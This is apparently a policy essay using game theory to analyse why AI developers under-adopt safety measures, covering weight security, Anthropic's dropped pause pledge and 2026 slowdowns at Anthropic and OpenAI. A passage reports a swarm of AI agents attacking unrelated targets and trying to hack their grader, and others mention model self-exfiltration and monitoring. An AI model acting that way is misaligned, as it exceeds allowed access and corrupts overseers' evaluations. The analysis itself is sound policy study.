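### A rule for sorting safeguards

A safeguard is worth adopting alone if its private return and the public benefit of one developer's adopting it together exceed its cost. If they don't, the safeguard may still be worth adopting jointly. Let *c* be the cost to each developer, *p* its private return, *a* the public benefit when one developer acts alone, and *A* the public benefit when all *n* developers act. Then the safeguard is worth adopting:

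- alone, if *p* + *a* > *c*;
- only in company, if *p* + *a* < *c* but *p* + *A*/*n* > *c*.

Suppose a misuse filter costs each of the three developers $30 million a year and brings each $10 million in private returns. Each percentage point cut from attackers' average success rate is worth $5 million to the public. If only one developer installs a filter and no attackers switch to another developer's model, the rate falls by six points. The filter's total benefit is then $40 million, so it is worth adopting. If half the attackers switch, the rate falls by only three points and the benefit is $25 million, which is less than the cost. If all three developers install filters, the rate falls by 18 points, which is worth $90 million to the public, or $30 million per filter. Adding the private return brings each filter's benefit to $40 million, so the three are worth adopting together.

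If the private return were $20 million instead, a filter adopted by only one developer would yield $35 million even if half the attackers switched, and would again be worth its cost. Better liability law or more demanding customers could therefore make a safeguard worth adopting alone, even if attackers behave the same way.

The rule assumes that a developer values the public benefit as much as its own money. A company that cared only about profit would not adopt a safeguard alone unless *p* exceeded *c*. The rule also treats rivals' decisions as fixed, although one company's choice may influence the others.

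Alignment work, containment and internal monitoring are generally worth adopting alone, because a developer that does so still gets about its full share of the benefit that joint adoption would bring. Misuse filters are also worth adopting alone, as long as they remain a small burden and not many attackers switch to other developers' models. Research is worth doing alone when the developer needs the results itself. A long delay is usually worthwhile only if other developers join, because it is a heavy burden and a lone developer can postpone a dangerous capability only by the length of its lead.

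### Weight security against states

The conditions that make a lone safeguard useless probably don't hold for an ordinary attacker, but they are much more likely to hold for a state intelligence agency trying to steal a model. Such an agency knows which companies have the best models, can try to break into several of them, and probably gains little from stealing a second model of similar ability.

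Suppose a state tries to steal models from all three developers. It has a 50 percent chance of success against each poorly protected company and a 5 percent chance against each well-protected one, and the attempts are independent. If all three are poorly protected, the state obtains at least one model 88 percent of the time. Strong security at one company lowers this to 76 percent, at two companies to 55 percent, and at all three to 14 percent. These numbers are again only illustrative. In this example, the first company to invest lowers the risk by about 11 percentage points, and the last lowers it by about 41. An equal share of the total reduction would be about 24 points, so a lone developer gets less than half of that for the same money.

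The cost is also very high, as RAND's doubts about SL5 suggest. Strong security against states therefore seems to need company.

Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem because one developer's measures lose much of their social value if others don't apply them broadly. In its current framework, Google recommends security at RAND's SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, but emphasizes that the whole field must adopt it. Anthropic recommends SL4 across the industry for the same reason.

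These companies would have to pay for the security, so they have an interest in finding that it achieves little when only one developer adopts it. Even by their reasoning, it has some value. If one developer has a clear lead, its model is the only one worth stealing, and strong security protects everyone until a less careful rival catches up. Google also notes that security helps prevent a model from copying itself out of the company. One developer's efforts reduce this loss-of-control risk whether or not its rivals are careful. Controls that prevent both theft and escape may be worth adopting even if rivals do not, and even when protection against theft would not justify their cost.

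A developer's security can also be stronger than its other defenses justify. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the biological threat required many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to provide that access.

More frontier developers would make the problem worse. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of having adequate security, the chance that all of them do is 73 percent with three developers and 59 percent with five. Varian similarly finds that when participants' costs differ, adding participants makes a system less reliable if reliability depends on the weakest link, but more reliable if it depends on total effort.

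Security could also cost less if developers acted together. Anthropic proposes that developers in a credible industry-wide safety regime prepare for the strongest plausible attackers outside it. These developers would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

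## Models of the collective-action problem: prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and race

Strong security against states protects the public mainly when every developer has it, so a company's decision to build it depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Writers on AI often call this a collective-action problem, but the term covers several situations that need different remedies. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses it for any situation in which everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each party believes it is in its interest not to. An older definition required that refusing to cooperate be in each party's interest regardless of what the others do. The 2019 paper requires only that refusing be in each party's interest given what it expects of the others, so its definition includes cases where every company would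 be careful if it trusted its rivals to do the same.

### Three games between two developers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race ahead or be careful, for example by holding back a model until strong safeguards are ready. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the outcome's value to the developer named in the row, and the second is its value to the rival. The numbers are invented and stand for everything a developer cares about, including profit and its own losses in a catastrophe.

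In a stag hunt, each developer prefers to do whatever the other does. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Rival careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Developer races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *q* be the probability that the rival will be careful. Being careful is worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Being careful is therefore at least as good as racing when *q* is at least two-thirds. Two companies that both prefer mutual care can still end up racing if each thinks the other is less than two-thirds likely to be careful.

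Raising the reward for racing alone from 3 to 5 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer careful | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Developer races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If its rival is careful, a developer now gets 5 by racing and 4 by being careful. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by being careful. Trust no longer helps, since even a developer that is certain its rival will be careful does better by racing. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each get 4 if both were careful.

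The third possibility, which we can call the catch-up game, involves a leader and a laggard. The leader has the same payoffs as in the stag hunt. The laggard expects to stay in second place if both developers are careful, but to have a chance of overtaking the leader if both race.

| Catch-up game | Laggard careful | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader careful | 4, 1 | 0, 5 |
| Leader races | 3, 0 | 2, 3 |

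The laggard races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too. Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, the laggard prefers mutual racing (3) to mutual care (1).

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries in a similar position. Each country's chance of winning depends on the size of the lead relative to the uncertainty about the technology. With one set of parameter values, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 27 percent if both countries pause to 50 percent if it races alone. Its incentive to race alone depends on how much better it is to win than to come second in a race that ends safely.

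The same two companies can face different games over different safeguards. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. Weight security could easily be a stag hunt. In the earlier example of theft by a state, the first company to invest cuts the risk by 11 points and the last cuts it by 41. A company might think the investment worth making for a 41-point cut but not for an 11-point one, in which case it will invest only if it expects the others to.

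### What each kind of pledge achieves

| Pledge | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Catch-up game, with the leader pledging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Both careful, if the rival believes it | Rival races, pledger gets 0 | Laggard races, leader gets 0 |
| Conditional, not binding | Both may be careful | Both race | Both race |
| Matching, binding and observable | Both careful | Both careful | Both race |

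An unconditional pledge works in the stag hunt because a rival facing a careful developer gets 4 from being careful and 3 from racing. The rival must think the developer is at least two-thirds likely to keep the pledge. In the other two games, a rival that believes the same pledge knows it can safely race alone.

In a non-binding conditional pledge, a developer announces that it will be careful if its rival is. In the stag hunt, neither developer gains by breaking this pledge once both expect care. But the pledge is weak evidence of what a developer will do, because one that plans to race also has a reason to make it, since its payoff is 3 instead of 2 if its rival is careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that believes its rival's pledge gains by breaking its own.

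A binding matching pledge commits a developer to be careful exactly when its rival is. The rival then cannot race alone and must choose between mutual care, worth 4, and mutual racing, worth 2. In the stag hunt, the developer would match a careful rival even without a pledge, so it only needs to be able to see what the rival is doing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pledge must also be binding, because the developer would otherwise race against a careful rival to get 5.

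The developer must also respond quickly. Suppose it needs a fraction *d* of the period to notice that its rival is racing and react. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival gets 5 for that fraction and 2 for the rest, or 2 + 3*d* in total. Cheating leaves the rival worse off only if *d* is less than two-thirds.

In the catch-up game, a matching pledge protects the leader from being left behind but doesn't stop the race, because the laggard gets 3 from mutual racing and only 1 from mutual care. The leader can't profitably pay the laggard to agree either, since the leader would gain 2 from the switch to mutual care and the laggard would lose 2. Only an outside rule helps. A penalty of more than 4 for racing would make the laggard careful whatever the leader did, and the leader would then choose to be careful too. The laggard would lose as much as the leader gained, so the case for the rule rests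 on harm to people outside both companies, which the table leaves out.

An outside rule can help even when it is too weak to make developers careful by itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty above 2 for racing makes being careful the better choice whatever the rival does. A penalty between 1 and 2 turns the game into a stag hunt, because being careful becomes the better response to a careful rival, while racing is still the better response to a racing one. Pledges that would have failed without the penalty can then succeed.

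Askell and colleagues list five factors that favor cooperation, and each has a counterpart in the stag hunt. High trust means a high *q*. The other four change the payoffs, and a change of one point in any of them lowers the trust that a developer needs from two-thirds to one-half:

- more shared upside, with mutual care worth 5 instead of 4;
- less exposure, with being careful alone worth 1 instead of 0;
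- less advantage from cheating, with racing alone worth 2 instead of 3;
- more shared downside, with mutual racing worth 1 instead of 2.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests that companies correct misconceptions about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and create incentives to meet safety standards. The paper assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, but notes that late entrants in other markets often do better by learning from the leader's research and mistakes. If that were true of AI, racing while others cooperate would be worth less, and a stag hunt would be more likely than a prisoner's dilemma.

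### Racing to the precipice

Real developers can cut safety a little at a time, rather than choosing between the two options in the tables. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI is a success with probability *s* and a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

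Suppose none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and the extra danger in that case reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or the team chooses full safety if that number is above 1.

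If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins. Its safety level is *Δ*/*e*, capped at 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it. If teams know only their own capability, the weakest ones take the greatest risks.

With *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

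| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% |

Adding a team increases the danger in every row. There is an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Knowing more about capabilities increases the danger here, although at low levels of enmity and *μ* it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

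Armstrong and colleagues don't include pledges, but their formulas can be used to work out the effect of one. With two teams whose capabilities are public, an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If the leader instead pledged full safety and kept its word, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the risk would fall to about 20 percent. The leader would lose the race, but everyone else would be much safer because the second team would no longer need to sacrifice as much safety to win. A third team close to the second would remove much of this benefit, as those two would then lower their safety levels to compete with each other.

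### A race with voluntary pledges

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) includes pledges in its model. Developers race in pairs over many rounds for a large prize. An unsafe developer saves the cost of precautions and moves *s* times as fast as a safe one, but risks losing everything in a disaster. Over time, developers tend to copy the strategies of those who do better.

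If the unsafe route is one and a half times as fast, the results depend on the risk of disaster as follows:

- Below 33 percent (1 − 1/*s*), the developers do better as a group by taking the risk.
- Above 78 percent (1 − 1/(3*s*)), they learn to be safe without any intervention.
- Between the two, safety would be better for the group, but unsafe behavior spreads.

Punishing all unsafe behavior helps in the middle range of risk, but in the low range it discourages risks worth taking. Han and colleagues therefore let each pair of developers make a safety agreement, which takes effect only if both accept it. A developer that breaks the agreement is slowed down as a penalty. Developers willing to commit act unsafely against those who refuse, so the arrangement is close to a binding matching pledge. In the middle range, it produced more safety than punishment alone, and it left developers free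 to take risks when the danger was low.

In this model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. The 33 percent boundary therefore excludes harm to bystanders, and a society that included it would want safety at much lower levels of risk. The model also simulates 100 developers who learn by imitation, which poorly describes three companies watching one another closely.

### When developers can respond to each other

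A race can look like a prisoner's dilemma in each round without being one overall. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses, the unsafe choice yields a higher payoff in every round, whatever the other company does. But each unsafe choice also raises the company's risk of losing all its winnings at the end.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that improve a technology until they decide to stop for good, where a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from improvement, each firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. In that case, if each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If the firms learn of each other's stopping slowly enough, both may continue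 until the disaster happens.

When firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Detection then has to become even faster before stopping is again in both firms' interest.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can pause and resume development. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and danger arises whenever the leading technology gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* from its own progress at full speed and shrink at rate *β* from its rival's. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If one firm races and its rival's behavior stays the same, the racing firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)*α*.

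With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, these gains are 0.5 and 1. The model measures the hazard of racing on the same scale. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, mutual racing and mutual pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead earns about 1.5 percent less by slowing down against a rival determined to race than by racing from the start. Above 1, mutual racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

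In the middle range, a simple conditional strategy can keep both firms at a safe pace without a contract. Each firm keeps to that pace as long as the other does, and races forever after any violation. The threat to race is credible because racing is the best reply to a racing rival, but hidden progress weakens it. If a firm can conceal its newest model for six months and *g* is ½, it can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track unreleased models could shorten this delay.

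In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about rivals makes races more dangerous. Teams choose a safety level only once, so they can use knowledge of a close rival only to cut safety. When firms can respond to each other over time, the same knowledge lets them punish cheating. Information about a rival's progress is therefore most helpful when firms can act on it after seeing what the rival does.

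Models also differ on whether fear of a shared catastrophe restrains the players. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared loss cancels out when a player compares its options, which makes sense if the player expects the same danger whoever wins. The fear of being beaten then drives the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the leader's own choices affect the danger, so a higher risk gives it more reason to hold back.

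*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one developer could achieve by slowing down. In its model, three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable, during the period when AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they race, each spends 50 percent, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule that served the laboratories' joint interest would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the probability to 6 percent. If only one laboratory slowed to the speed set by that rule, the other two would each cut their share from 50 to 35 percent. The probability would fall to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

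These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would choose the 50 percent share.

Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge by all three laboratories to slow down would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. Each laboratory in the model chooses one constant share for the whole period, so none can punish another for cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish cheating, so a voluntary slowdown sometimes lasts. Whether real developers can sustain a slowdown depends largely on how quickly they would notice a violation.

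### Which game are developers playing?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition that said competitive pressure prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the situation as "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because a laboratory that slowed down alone would risk defeat. That risk is present in all three games, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires that a laboratory would race even if it were certain that every rival had stopped.

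At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so," and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well. Fudenberg and Koh take these answers to suggest that each firm would like to slow down if its rivals did, which would make the game a stag hunt. The answers are only weak evidence, because an executive who planned to race would also have a reason to encourage others to pause.

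The adviser who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy denies that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, as part of a wider argument against promising to pause alone. The adviser argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. This doesn't by itself rule out a prisoner's dilemma, in which a rival's restraint is also an opportunity. It matters more whether those companies would accept a pause that also applied to them. If they would, a binding matching pledge could work. If they would rather have everyone race, they are laggards in a catch-up game and would refuse the pledge.

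Different models could fit different companies. The three leading developers might be in a stag hunt with one another while a company some months behind them is determined to race. The leaders could then agree to pause together, but only until that company caught up.

Leaders that pause might have longer before a follower catches up than their lead suggests, because the follower learns from them and has less to copy once they stop. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two countries, assumes that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. This requires about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress to come from ideas that spread from the leader. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Once a follower catches up, the leaders' pause would no longer delay the most advanced models, and only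 a rule that also bound the follower could do so.

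## The argument against promising to pause alone

If a company's pause does little good unless the developers behind it are also bound to pause, the company has reason not to promise one alone. Anthropic drew that conclusion in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause. It published its reasons with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the adviser who led the rewrite defended them at greater length.

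The adviser thinks pausing alone could someday be right, but argues against promising to do it because the promise would have to describe the right circumstances in advance, and the adviser doubts anyone can do that.

The argument has six premises. Those about total risk, rivals and position together imply that a careful company makes the world less safe by pausing alone. Those about governments and self-deception are aimed at people who would still want the promise, either as a warning to governments or as a way for the company to discipline itself.

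### 1. What matters is total risk

Anthropic judges a pause by its effect on the combined danger from all developers' models. By itself, this standard favors pausing, because a model that nobody has trained can't help a terrorist or escape from its developer's servers. In the earlier example, a year's pause by one of three developers cut the public's exposure from 30 model-months to 18. Pausing raises total risk only if it makes the other companies' models more dangerous, or removes something that was making them safer.

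A critic can object that total risk is the wrong standard for a company's own conduct. If a developer releases a model it believes is dangerously unprotected and people die as a result, it is responsible for their deaths, even if as many would have died because of a rival's model. The adviser accepts that a pause might be right for reasons other than its consequences, which leaves room for this objection.

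Anthropic could reply that a developer's clean conscience does not help the people at risk. If a pause would increase their chance of dying, they would presumably want the company to continue. But a company needs good evidence that pausing would be worse before it endangers other people for that reason, and that evidence has to come from the claims about its rivals and its own position.

### 2. A lone pause would hardly slow the others

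The adviser expects a lone pause to spur other developers on, and probably to help them raise money and recruit staff.

The best objection is that followers depend on the companies they follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

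In that scenario, however, all the American companies wait. When one developer stops alone, followers can still learn from the other two leaders, which are close enough to the pausing company to continue without its help. The drafting argument therefore supports a national slowdown much better than a lone one.

### 3. It would cost the careful developer its position

The loss depends on the length of the pause. In February, Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would, within two years, cross thresholds that called for protection against state-backed attackers. The adviser saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. In the earlier example, a developer lost its lead by pausing for only one year.

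A company could slow down instead of stopping. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous step's computing power, so a developer that gives up a large share of its computers falls behind less than one might expect. Suppose a developer's computing power quadruples every year and its models improve only for that reason. Giving up half of its computers would set it back six months, the time its computing power takes to double.

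Losing six months matters little to a country that is well ahead, but six months is twice the lead that any of the three leading developers is likely to have. So the objection is again stronger when applied to a group that slows down together. A lone developer keeps its position only if its pause is short or covers a small part of its work.

### 4. The position is worth more to safety than the pause

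Anthropic argues that if it fell behind, it would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Amodei adds that a successful company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices to compete. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

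But he concedes that a company that isn't in the lead can still start a race to the top, though with less force, and that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses both concessions against him. If Anthropic can get others to adopt better practices from second or joint first place, it has less reason to push the frontier forward, and pushing it forward also draws rivals into a race toward superintelligence. Mowshowitz also thinks the standard Anthropic regards as the top is still far too low.

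The adviser replies that a company that paused for a year might fall behind several competitors, not just one, and have less revenue for research and less appeal to the candidates whose choices give Amodei his influence. The adviser also argues that the leading company is the most credible one to propose an industry-wide pause.

These points support staying near the front, but they don't establish that doing so is worth more than the time a pause would provide. That time has become more valuable. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to reveal much about how advanced AI goes wrong. He thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He means a coordinated slowdown, but alignment research that a single company published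 during a pause would also help its rivals.

Another problem is who judges whether the argument's premise is true. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. The listing raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A financial interest is a good reason to ask for more than the company's own assurance, though it doesn't make the premise false.

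Anthropic did not quantify the value of its position in its February announcement. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slowed down alone cut the probability of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, so it would be right to keep racing only if its position reduced the risk by more than that in some other way. The threshold would be lower under less alarming assumptions. Of the six premises, this one has the least evidence, even though the rest of the argument depends on it most.

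### 5. The pause would not alert governments

A company might pause alone to convince governments that the danger is real. Anthropic once hoped that each crossing of its thresholds would give it evidence to convince governments and other companies. Instead, it found that models can spend a long time in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity".

Biological weapons are its main example. Anthropic's models pass most of the tests of biological knowledge that are quick and easy to run, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But good test results don't prove that a model would help someone succeed in a laboratory, so the company can't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish. Nine months after Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections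 as a precaution, the adviser said the company still had no compelling evidence of high risk.

The adviser expected that a company pausing in these conditions would look deluded and make later warnings less believable. Politicians were also slow to act. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

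Williams and Freund object that a pause is a credible signal. They don't expect the same public reaction if a company instead publishes a report that calls the risk unacceptably high and explains why it is releasing the model anyway. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland is describing a national policy, but a single company could also announce a pause with an end date or an exit clause, and would lose far less than by promising to stay stopped until its safeguards were adequate.

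Events later in 2026 weakened the premise in the case of cyberattacks. In the breakout that reached Hugging Face's servers, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei cites the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown. The other is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. By the end of November, there was a White House accord that favored placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and a hotline between the United States and China for reporting incidents. The grey zone was shorter for cyberattacks than it has been for biological weapons, but an accident did more to end it than any company's restraint.

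Some reactions to Anthropic's delay that month were as dismissive as the adviser had predicted. One start-up founder called Amodei's accompanying proposals "Skynet with a press office", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The founder mainly objected to the regulation Amodei wanted, which suggests a company weakens its signal by asking for new rules when it pauses.

### 6. A rigid promise tempts a company to deny the danger

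Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop development if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. The adviser describes enormous pressure to conclude that models fell below those thresholds or that safeguards were on track, but maintains that the company made no unreasonable judgments. Anthropic could also have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it says this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

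But the same rigidity produced real safeguards. The adviser believes Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak without something like the old policy. Filters depend on work by people across the company who have other priorities, and a requirement nobody could ignore made them cooperate.

The adviser replies that this worked because the target was difficult but achievable. Runners do better trying to beat their own best time than trying to set a world record, and security against the strongest states was like a world record. This is a good reason to promise only what a company can do, but a weaker reason to remove the penalty for failing, since a company could keep the penalty and let an outside body decide whether a model has crossed the line.

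Anthropic's behavior since the change gives the premise some support. In November 2026 it announced that it had reached its threshold for automated research, although doing so no longer required a pause. But METR had found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold in July, so removing the pause requirement didn't make the judgment quick or easy.

Amodei still makes one very broad promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. No test result triggers this promise, so it doesn't tempt the company to fudge one, but outsiders also can't tell when the company should have stopped. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects Anthropic to notice the danger in time and then act.

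### Mythos and the four months before general release

Three developments in 2026 give some evidence about how rivals respond to a lone delay and what it costs. None was a complete halt.

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anyone could easily verify this restraint because the public had no access to Mythos, but only Anthropic knew when the model was ready and how large its lead had been.

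OpenAI didn't match the restriction when it released the similarly capable GPT-5.5 in April. In September it limited access to the strongest cyber tools of a later model, Astra (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged that the limit would also prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate repair work on their systems. It may have been following Anthropic's example, but it also had a serious incident of its own to respond to.

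The episode supports the claim that a lone delay does little to slow rivals. It gives less support to the claim that the company that delays loses its position, because Anthropic set a new record on Epoch AI's index in November. But a company that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally and train its successor, so it loses sales and attention but much less of its technical progress.

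### OpenAI's slowdown on Astra

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had "critical" cyber capabilities (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Such a model can, for instance, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's safety framework then required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

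OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that the slowdown included a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from trial and error, on the newest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other Astra experiments that had not yet moved to more secure systems. OpenAI also required automated monitoring of all work in which Astra used tools. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

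OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It gave a figure only for monitoring, which needed about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Outsiders had to rely on the company for the dates and extent of the pauses. Competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google began launching its Gemini 4 models in mid-October.

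OpenAI seems to have kept its competitive position, since GPT-6.2 Astra was at the top of Epoch AI's index by late November. But the pause lasted only two weeks, and some of the work continued throughout.

The case is awkward for Anthropic's adviser, who wrote in February that no frontier company would slow down by a significant amount because of a policy like this. Six months later, OpenAI did slow down under such a policy. It acted on a danger it could not rule out and announced, despite the consequences, that its model might have crossed a threshold. Whether it slowed down by a significant amount is debatable, and the Hugging Face incident had also given it strong reasons to slow down that were unrelated to its framework.

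### Anthropic's delay of its next model

Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January because it wanted better security and alignment first, according to a passage of Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic's old policy would have required much the same thing. The company therefore paused alone for at least six weeks, after declining in February to promise that it would.

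Anthropic took other steps at about the same time. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models. It postponed the full internal use of one model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It also adopted an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt.

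The visible burden was mostly on staff time. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur. It found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The adviser had worried that the old policy's focus on protecting model weights was drawing effort away from ordinary security, and the number of issues suggests that much of that work still needed doing.

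Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, stopping all progress for six weeks would have set Anthropic back about 1.6 points, which is less than the margin of error on some scores.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent, to $106.45, on the day of the announcement. This is poor evidence that investors thought the delay cost nothing. They already knew of a delay of more than a month, which the company had disclosed on October 26 in the document it filed before its stock-market listing. The shares had also risen by only about 8 percent in early trading, and Tech Trenches adds that funds tracking the MSCI indexes had to buy them at the close that day.

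Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or could check the start date, and that Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough. The October filing makes it likely that the company did postpone something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The 14-day rule is harder to check, since the company decides what counts as safety research and what counts as work on capabilities. METR's evaluators could in principle examine both, but Mowshowitz reports that AI companies have given evaluators less access than employees have.

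Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. It was evidently not slowing its releases that autumn, but the launches came before Amodei's November 30 announcement, so they don't show how Google will respond to it.

### How far a delay postpones dangerous capabilities

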